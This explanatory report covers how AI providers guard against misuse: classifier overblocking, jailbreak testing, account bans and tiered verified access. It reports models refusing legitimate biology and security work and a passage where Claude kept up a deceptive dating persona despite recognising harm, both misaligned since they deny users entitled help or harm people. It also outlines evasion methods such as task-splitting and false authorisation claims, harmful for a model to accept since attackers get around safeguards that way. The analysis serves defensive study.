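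Anthropic also blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless. It calls this band the safety margin, and a request has to look very clearly safe to fall outside it. Widening the margin blocks more attackers but also more innocent users. Anthropic made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and accepted the extra false positives to make the model's other abilities widely available.

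At launch, the company reported that its safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes every fallback, even justified ones, so it is an upper limit on disruption, not a false positive rate. But if malicious users are nearly as rare as one in 10,000, almost all of the interrupted sessions came from people who meant no harm.

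Anthropic uses "false positive" more narrowly. Its system card applies the term to uses that the classifier is not intended to block. When the classifier blocks a professional from using Fable 5 to test the network of a client who hired her, it is working as intended. Anthropic would therefore not count the block as an error, even though she has lost the use of the model for legitimate work.

### The block on biology

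Anthropic's broadest block was on biology. Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had covered a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but the company was no longer certain this was enough. It was concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. Models of Fable 5's class could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and they outperformed specialised protein models without being trained for the task. Researchers use such viruses to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

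Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August the company rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content, to describe harmless uses in much more detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples based on those rules. In testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent, so by Anthropic's later standard, most of the biology requests that Fable 5 turned away at launch had been safe to answer.

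After the update, people could ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results or explain symptoms. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional biologists and drug developers could not use Fable 5 for much of their work. This is hard to fix because some drug research can look very similar to research on a poison. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

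### Attempts to break the safeguards

The safety margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only gets a user into the margin, where requests are unlikely to be dangerous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them.

Before the launch, Anthropic ran a bug bounty that paid outsiders to find weaknesses, and over 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. Outside organisations that Anthropic engaged to attack the model on long tasks also found none, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief initial testing period. Another partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak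 techniques.

These results are good evidence that an attacker who copies a known trick will fail, but weaker evidence about skilled and patient attackers. A thousand hours is about half a year's work for one person, and even the thousands of hours Anthropic cites for all its testing are few compared with the time attackers have after a release. The British result is also a warning, because the testers had so little time. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make them so slow and costly to develop that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

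The jailbreak that caused the most trouble was minor, according to Anthropic. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it issued an order that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the demonstration.

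Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. On marginal risk alone, the classifier looks like it did more harm than good, because it inconvenienced ordinary programmers while several other models offered the same help. There was still a reason to block the technique, since one that works on a trivial task might later work on a dangerous one. But two months later Anthropic decided to let Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, which is largely what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

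### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the difficulty was that governments and AI developers had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Security experts have had a common scoring system for ordinary software flaws for years. Anthropic began drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

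An assessor scores the jailbreak on four points and adds up the scores to get a level:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models he needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily he could obtain the technique.

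The assessor can raise the resulting level, for instance if the jailbreak has exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software, which became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have counted as severe because it would have given attackers something new. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the level is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it.

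This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. The Amazon technique would probably have scored at or near zero on this scale, which supports Anthropic's view that the technique did not justify withdrawing the model. But the scale compares each jailbreak with the tools available at the time, including other AI models, so it has the "boiling frog" problem that affects marginal risk in general. As ordinary models become better at hacking, the same jailbreak scores lower even though attackers can do more than before. Developers also have an interest in a scale that makes their own failures look minor, so governments should not leave the drafting to them.

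### Complaints and later changes

Security professionals had complained about Anthropic's filters before Fable 5. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes developers and researchers whose harmless requests an earlier model had blocked. After Fable 5 came out, the French site Developpez.com reported in *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* that even simple tasks such as analysing code set off the filters, which researchers believed were reacting to keywords. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US took Anthropic's 5 per cent figure to be a false positive rate and said their team had seen many more legitimate prompts blocked. Terms central to routine defence, including "CVE", the label for a publicly catalogued flaw, often triggered a fallback.

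These accounts are anecdotal but compatible with Anthropic's figure. That figure is an average over all sessions, including those of many people who never mention security, so it can stay below 5 per cent even if the few who work on security all day are constantly interrupted.

Independent evaluators found the same unevenness, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. Artificial Analysis, which compares models on a broad set of tasks, saw fallbacks on about 8 per cent of them. The rate was about 35 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 per cent of biology and cybersecurity questions.

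Vals AI's results also show that a fallback model can greatly reduce the effect of refusals on users. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56 per cent and ranked 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore supplied correct answers to about 38 per cent of the questions. Users lost very little on exam questions like these, but they probably lost more on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6 per cent where Opus 4.8 took over, though those tasks may have been harder.

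Evaluators objected that they could not tell what they were measuring. Scores that include fallbacks mix the results of two models, while testing without the classifiers measures a product that the public can't use. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic's 30-day data retention would have exposed its private questions.

Anthropic accepted much of the criticism, admitting at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and promising to narrow them. But its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* also offered the complaints as a sign of how strong the safeguards were. That doesn't follow, because a filter can block a lot of harmless work and still be easy for a skilled attacker to get round. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* was more sympathetic. It found the filters quite sensitive, but considered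 Anthropic within its rights and consistent in applying them, since users are told when they trigger a filter.

Later models blocked fewer requests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards, partly because Anthropic now allowed searches for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocked such searches in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software, because attackers are more likely than defenders to have only that form. It also still blocked penetration testing and writing exploits.

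Fable 5.2 followed in November. In early testing, it produced about 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, including about 60 per cent fewer in cybersecurity and 40 per cent fewer in biology, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. If this cybersecurity reduction and the earlier one from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 apply to the same kind of work, Fable 5.2 blocks about a sixth as much of it as Fable 5 did.

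Anthropic's less powerful Opus models changed in the same direction. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the share of one benchmark that triggered Opus 5's classifiers had fallen from 42 per cent to 5 per cent, with little change in measured resistance to attack. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra makes fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor and handles harmful requests more safely, but gives no rate for either.

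Almost all of these figures count blocked requests, which a company can reduce simply by letting more through, so evidence about resistance to attack matters as much. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1, which outsiders had tested before its release. Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker that tried to get answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker got useful answers to only two, both dual-use. These results suggest that much of the original overblocking was avoidable, and that better classifiers can reduce it without an obvious loss of protection.

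### Authority and intent

Better classifiers still can't separate attackers from defenders when both send the same request. Asking users to state their purpose doesn't help much. *Navigating Dual-Use*, by the AI security company Irregular, points out that an attacker can say he is testing his own system. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 was somewhat readier than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify.

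An attacker can also keep his purpose out of the conversation. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from that model alone. The safeguards blocked requests that revealed the objective. But in four sessions, the testers produced an exploit by combining material from Fable 5.1 with the critical steps from a less capable model. The requests to Fable 5.1 never revealed the overall objective, and the material it provided was of a kind that Anthropic's rules allow. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced similar results unaided, so the added risk was probably small. A filter strict enough to stop this method would also have blocked ordinary defensive and educational requests.

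A criminal and a hospital security team testing its own network can ask for the same exploit, so screening by content alone treats them alike. To treat them differently, the provider needs information about the user, such as the account's history, a verified identity or proof that the system's owner has agreed to the test.

Irregular suggests that, besides simply allowing or refusing a request, a provider can allow it but monitor the user, allow it only after some verification, or refuse it and keep watching. Similarly, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Anthropic says that whether high-risk work is legitimate or harmful depends on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", neither of which its classifiers can establish from the request.

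## Finding and removing malicious accounts

When the wording of a request doesn't reveal its purpose, a provider can look at what else the account has done. Someone who asks for help finding flaws in a program may well be its developer. That becomes much less likely if the same account later asks how to copy passwords off a server, and then how to hide a program from antivirus software.

Many harmful projects consist largely of ordinary tasks that there is no good reason to block when each request is judged alone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Russian procurement manager who used Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches. Any office might need these, but together they formed a scheme to evade European trade controls. In another case, an Iranian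 user was building malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the job into smaller pieces across later sessions.

### From a log to a ban

To look for patterns, a provider needs records. It can log requests and answers along with network addresses, email addresses and payment details, and run classifiers over these records. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes the simplest version, in which the provider marks a user as high-risk if a filter keeps blocking their requests. The provider then warns the user, reduces their access for a while or bans them.

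A provider can also score accounts. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a score from 0 to 100 to each of 832 accounts that Anthropic had already banned for hacking-related misuse. The score is the sum of three parts: how threatening the user appears to be, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and how much damage followed or could have followed. The researchers add the parts because multiplying them would give a total of zero whenever one part was zero, as with a criminal who has working malware but no known victim. But addition also gives points to an inexperienced user who creates a self-spreading attack program by accident. A high score is therefore a good reason to investigate an account, but not strong enough evidence to close it automatically.

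The number of attack techniques an account used Claude for was a poor guide to its risk. The median account had used it for 16 techniques and the user with the highest risk score for 30, but several low-risk accounts exceeded 30. The riskiest users differed from the rest in using Claude inside networks they had already broken into. The 54 accounts that used it to move from one compromised computer to others had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. Part of that gap may come from the scoring method, which weights this activity heavily.

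One person can run many accounts, so investigators look for signs that connect them. In one case, Anthropic found that an account had logged in through the same proxies (intermediary computers that hide a user's location) as a banned network of accounts. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had drafted a grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus. A single score for the account would have combined all these customers' activity.

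Linking accounts can also implicate some that have done nothing harmful. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a freelance group in Russia that was building software for attack drones, and eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work. Closing accounts like these makes it harder for the group to carry on, but it may punish a colleague who knew nothing about the drones.

For serious cases, Anthropic has a threat intelligence team that examines the evidence, looks for links to known groups and works out who may have been harmed. Most of the people a detector flags may be innocent, so this review protects users as well as helping to catch offenders. The provider can then limit what the user gets, as OpenAI does for flagged users of GPT-6 Astra. It can also ban the account and any linked to it, warn the victims, or pass evidence to the police or another authority.

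### What investigators caught, and when

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected break-ins that it attributes to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave these to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate in isolation, but the sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the campaign. The speed of the requests, several per second at the peak, showed that the attacks ran with little human help.

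Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them, and notifying affected organisations and the authorities. The group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a handful. In one break-in, Claude had extracted password data and created a hidden account for later access. The group also appears to have handed its access to other teams. Banning its Claude accounts could not undo any of this, so warning the victims may have mattered more.

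In April 2026, Anthropic found a fraud that was less sophisticated but reached far more people. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, although Claude operated about three-quarters of the profiles. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy in-app coins once they used up their message quota. The studio hired real people to make video calls to make users less suspicious.

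Claude's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange showed the deception or the payments. In a few exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Anthropic banned the accounts of the studio and its employees, and passed details to other AI companies and to Apple and Google, whose app-store checks the studio had evaded. Anthropic does not estimate how much money users lost.

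Careless use of AI can also expose an operation that hardly depends on AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers one influence campaign run from Russia and another from Iran. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and so gave OpenAI a description of their campaign.

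The operators claimed, for instance, to have posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine. These featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one such event took place. After Polish media covered it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country. But the operators also took credit for events they had not caused, so their reports alone were not reliable evidence.

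The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The articles appeared from July 2025 to October 2026 (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). OpenAI banned the accounts behind the Russian and Iranian campaigns, but by then some of the articles had been in circulation for over a year. Posts by one of the invented journalists were still on the American site Daily Kos when NPR covered the case.

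Losing ChatGPT probably hindered the Russian group little, because AI-generated fakes were a small part of its work and its staff could write their own reports. The Iranian group had more to lose. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the group produce writing authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

All these operations did some harm before the bans. That is hard to avoid because a pattern takes time to emerge, and a provider that acts on the first few signs will ban more innocent people.

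### Keeping conversations for safety

A provider can't find patterns unless it has some access to what users did earlier. Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider does not store their requests and answers after processing them. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered that a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude was using a zero-retention service to hide the content of their work. Some of the researchers had military ties. The investigation began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research into genetic changes that would affect how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity.

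When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it made data retention compulsory for both models. The company keeps all requests and answers for 30 days, on every platform that offers the models (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*, 2026). Anthropic said the records would help it detect attacks that span many requests, and find and reduce false positives. It promised not to train models on the data, to log all human access to it and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Customers who insisted on zero retention could keep using Anthropic's older models.

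Most of the customers who lose privacy when a provider keeps records are honest. A law firm or hospital has to trust another company with confidential material for a month, and thieves or courts could obtain data that would otherwise not exist. Thirty days of records would cover the ten-day investigation of the Chinese break-ins, but not the whole Iranian campaign, which ran for over a year. To follow a campaign that long, a provider would have to keep at least its flags or summaries for longer.

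On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for monitoring customers without keeping their data. It looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI was still testing it with early customers.

The Stack reported that Anthropic had been developing similar automated monitoring with more than 100 customers, who would keep the data on infrastructure they controlled. By early September, Anthropic was backing away from compulsory data retention after businesses objected, according to Willing (2026) in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud. Anthropic planned to introduce it in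 phases from autumn 2026 and kept its standard retention policy for other customers.

Both systems should reduce how much a provider's staff can read, but that may also make mistakes harder to correct. An automated signal could have alerted Anthropic to a problem with the dating apps, but its investigators learned much of what they know from the studio's documentation. Investigators also can't easily clear an innocent customer without seeing the material that caused the alarm. If the customer holds the only copy, the provider has to ask for it, and a malicious customer has good reason to refuse.

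Clifford mentions another way to protect privacy, reporting broad patterns of misuse without having staff examine individuals' data. Anthropic introduced such a system, Clio, in December 2024. In Clio, Claude summarised conversations without identifying details, software grouped similar summaries, and Claude described each group that was large enough. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, even though no single conversation broke the rules.

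Clio is suited to finding misuse repeated across many accounts, but it may miss a lone attacker because it leaves out small groups to protect privacy. Anthropic's newer self-assessment method can pick out a single conversation, but it is more intrusive because human reviewers may read the conversations Claude ranks highest.

### Returning users and divided work

A banned user can often open another account. The operator of the life-science platform regained access within days of Anthropic's bans, and within weeks was using subscriptions registered to new identities. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian influence operation that was using OpenAI's models again a year after the company exposed it in October 2024.

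Operators of large networks keep accounts in reserve. Anthropic says that Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training its own models, and quickly switched to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them so it can act against them all together. It can also require proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. Offenders still lose time and money when their accounts are banned, but for a well-funded group that may be only a minor nuisance.

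Offenders also split their work between providers, so that no company sees all of it. The dating-app studio used Claude for the automated conversations and other companies' models for the pictures and its human workers' replies. The life-science platform sent a competitor's more permissive model the questions that Claude would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions a similar case, in which a Russian operation used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators.

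Companies can partly make up for this by sharing what they find. OpenAI told Anthropic about a banned operation that had returned to OpenAI's platform, and Anthropic then found an account producing political posts in Kenya. The user had asked Claude for batches of 50 tweets that would look like spontaneous public opinion. Anthropic removed the account and judged that the posts had not reached any real people.

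Companies share information such as web domains, network addresses and descriptions of an offender's methods. Anthropic publishes some of it and gives the rest privately to the companies concerned. Sharing makes it harder for offenders to move from one provider to the next, but it could also spread mistakes. If several companies acted on the same wrong accusation, an innocent user could lose access to all their services at once without knowing where the accusation came from. In the Kenyan case, Anthropic investigated for itself before removing the account, which is a sensible safeguard.

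### Innocent users and appeals

Sometimes the owner of a suspicious account is a victim. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole companies' API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To the provider, such traffic looks like a legitimate customer's, and a ban would cut off the company whose key was stolen.

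A ban doesn't always mean that the provider believes the user is malicious. In May 2026, Anthropic closed the accounts of two researchers working on venoms and toxins because they were using Claude from places Anthropic does not serve. The company says it is not claiming that they intended harm.

A banned user can log in to Claude's website and fill in an appeal form, and Anthropic says its staff can then investigate further. The company promises to reply as soon as it can but sets no deadline. No AI Lockout, a campaign about account bans, argues that users should get a real review and a real reason for the decision.

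Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans, according to its *Platform Security* (2025). Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025. *No AI Lockout* quotes the company's figures of 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the same period. The share of appeals that succeeded therefore fell from about 4.2 per cent to about 3.3 per cent.

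The 1,700 reversals were only about 0.1 per cent of all bans in that period, but most banned users did not appeal, so neither this figure nor the success rate of appeals measures how often bans were wrong. If users who did not appeal were innocent as often as those who did, Anthropic wrongly banned about 47,000 accounts in six months. The true number may be much lower, since people who create fake accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal. It may also be higher, because Anthropic reviews its own decisions and some innocent people give up or open a new account.

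Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. This total includes accounts banned for breaking its terms or location rules, so it doesn't measure how many people were trying to do harm. Human investigators can't have examined more than a small fraction of these accounts. Even if only one ban in 1,000 was wrong, Anthropic closed 11,400 accounts by mistake.

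### What threat reports can show

A single confirmed case in a threat report is enough to show that a method of misuse works. But threat reports are poor evidence of how common misuse is, because providers can publish only the cases they catch, and they choose which of those to include. Anthropic says its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found.

The same problem affects larger samples. Guru and colleagues selected 832 accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail about what the users had done. The share they rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 per cent between the first and second halves of the year to March 2026. They think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

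Outsiders can check some of what providers publish. The Peruvian report of the school event is one example. In another, NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the invented Iranian journalists on one site, the Middle East Monitor. Claims about who was behind an account are harder to check because the evidence is often in private logs. Providers also have an interest in making their safeguards look effective. Anthropic reports that it found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos models, which could mean that the safeguards worked or that some attackers escaped notice.

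None of these reports gives the share of malicious users that a provider catches. The Kenyan account shows that Anthropic misses some, since it found that operation only after a tip from OpenAI. A provider could get a better estimate by hiring testers to run harmless imitation campaigns from ordinary-looking accounts, without telling its investigators, and recording how many campaigns the investigators find and how long they take.

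## Giving verified users more than the public gets

A provider can judge an account by its history, but a security professional who has just signed up has none. If she asks for an exploit to test her employer's network, a strict filter will block the request. Trusted access lets her show in advance who she is and what she is authorised to do, so the provider can lift some of the limits for her while keeping them for everyone else. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most security work, and that professionals who qualify can apply for versions that block less.

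Researchers had proposed this approach before the companies adopted it widely. *Asymmetry by Design*, published in 2025, calls it differential access, which means arranging access to AI hacking skills so that defenders gain more than attackers. It describes a range of policies, from promoting access to low-risk tools, to managing access to riskier ones, to denying access to the most dangerous by default. Even under the strictest policy, some defenders would get early access so they could prepare before attackers obtained similar tools.

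*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, also from 2025, applies the idea to individual answers. A provider would sort dual-use content into categories and give each category only to users with matching credentials. A penetration tester could then get an exploit but not instructions for growing a virus, and a virologist could get those instructions but not the exploit. OpenAI and Anthropic now run similar schemes, but with a few broad tiers instead of many narrow categories.

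### OpenAI: from Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber trial in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and a few organisations could get more permissive models by invitation. Willison (2026) writes in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* that the check involved a photo of a government identity document, which a company called Persona processed.

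In April, OpenAI announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with higher tiers for people willing to provide more evidence that they were defenders. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security requests. The model could also look for flaws in compiled programs, work that Anthropic still blocked for the public in Fable 5.1.

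OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses example requests to show how the levels of access differ. In one example, a user asks for a program that demonstrates a publicly known software flaw. With the standard safeguards, the user gets either a warning or safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a system runs an affected version. A user with trusted access gets the working program and can use it to confirm that a repair has fixed the flaw.

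The other request is to try the exploit on a live website. Even for a user with trusted access, GPT-5.5 only offers to help check her own systems without attacking them. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group for work such as penetration testing, builds the attack tool and uses it to break into a practice target. OpenAI did not intend this version to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the levels differ mainly in what the model agrees to do.

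OpenAI chose these examples and shows only one reply at each level, so they illustrate the policy but don't measure how reliably it works. They also show a gap in the policy, because an approved user may have no right to attack a particular site. The request to attack the website includes an address but no evidence that the user owns the site or has the owner's permission, yet GPT-5.5-Cyber complies because OpenAI has approved the user.

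Approved accounts are valuable to thieves, so OpenAI also tightened its login rules. Since 1 October 2026, every individual with trusted access has needed a paid plan, the Advanced Account Security setting and at least one physical security key. The key is a small device that proves its presence to the genuine website using a secret that a fake login page can't copy. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. Organisations go through a separate process, and in May they could instead attest that their own login systems resisted phishing.

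The programme is now called Daybreak. In August, OpenAI divided it into two tiers, Blue and Red (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). Red, the higher tier, came with a more advanced security model, according to Moon's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (2026).

The tiers became more important with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, making it the company's first model to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI expected its safeguards to hinder legitimate work more than it wanted in the long run. It planned to open Astra's advanced security skills to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak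 Blue.

As of November, Blue users could get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but still had the standard safeguards on Astra. OpenAI required Red access for fewer refusals from Astra and said it was working to extend this to Blue. An independent researcher with Blue access therefore has to choose between Astra, which is more capable but refuses much of her work, and less capable models that refuse less of it.

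All Red organisations can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but they must apply separately for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI launched on 5 November, and can reach it only from network addresses they have registered. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the limits that researchers set. This training reduces the risk that the model will accidentally act on the wrong system, but it doesn't help if a researcher deliberately sets the wrong limits.

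Approved users still face some restrictions. In May, users with trusted access to GPT-5.5 could not get help with stealing credentials, hiding inside a network, deploying malware or breaking into other people's systems. Daybreak users may have a request refused, slowed or sent to another model if it looks like offensive cyber activity or is too ambiguous.

### Anthropic: from Glasswing to three tiers

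In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which initially gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had held back from the public because of its hacking ability. The partners included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic also ran an earlier Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on its less capable Opus and Sonnet models. It aimed to decide those applications within two business days. The security vendor ArmorCode had joined by August, according to Lagonsin's *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (2026).

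In June, Anthropic opened Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. It chose partners whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing's 200 or so partners were at most about one in a thousand of those expected to need them.

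Anthropic was hurrying because it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. That makes giving a small group early access easier to justify, since the group could repair the most widely used software first. But the head start was temporary, and defenders outside the group were losing time.

On 6 October, Anthropic combined the two programmes into a new Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. The details below come from Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*.

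| Tier | Work it is meant to allow | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit; an individual's access covers only that person | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer because of high demand |
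| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual who applies for Defense access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work.

Red Team applicants must provide evidence that they test systems professionally. A security firm can show a recognised testing accreditation, or that a public register recently credited it with finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, advertises its testing services, employs at least two certified testers, and can show a recent report, contract or client reference. A company's in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves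 each test in advance.

Applicants for Specialized access must show that they have permission to test critical systems, and must explain what the Red Team tier prevents them from doing. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. An organisation doesn't qualify just by running a power station, because most of its defensive work fits in the Defense tier.

Some activities remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working) and mass destruction of data. Anthropic also prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, though this rule mainly catches careless attackers.

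The tiers differ greatly in how much they block. On CyScenarioBench, a set of 50 hacking tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt for users outside the programme. They blocked 46 of the 50 for Defense users and none for Red Team users, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). With Red Team access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards.

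On these tasks, most of the extra access comes with the step from Defense to Red Team. That supports Anthropic's decision to admit Defense users in two days and examine Red Team applicants more closely. But it also means the filters offer little protection if someone is given Red Team access by mistake. The test doesn't show how often Defense users are blocked from work their tier should allow, which Anthropic warns still happens.

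None of the tiers changes the biology safeguards. A toxicologist can't use the programme to get past the filter that blocks her work, even if her employer has the highest level of access. This fits the idea of matching credentials to content, because skill at breaking into computers is not evidence of someone's reasons for studying poisons.

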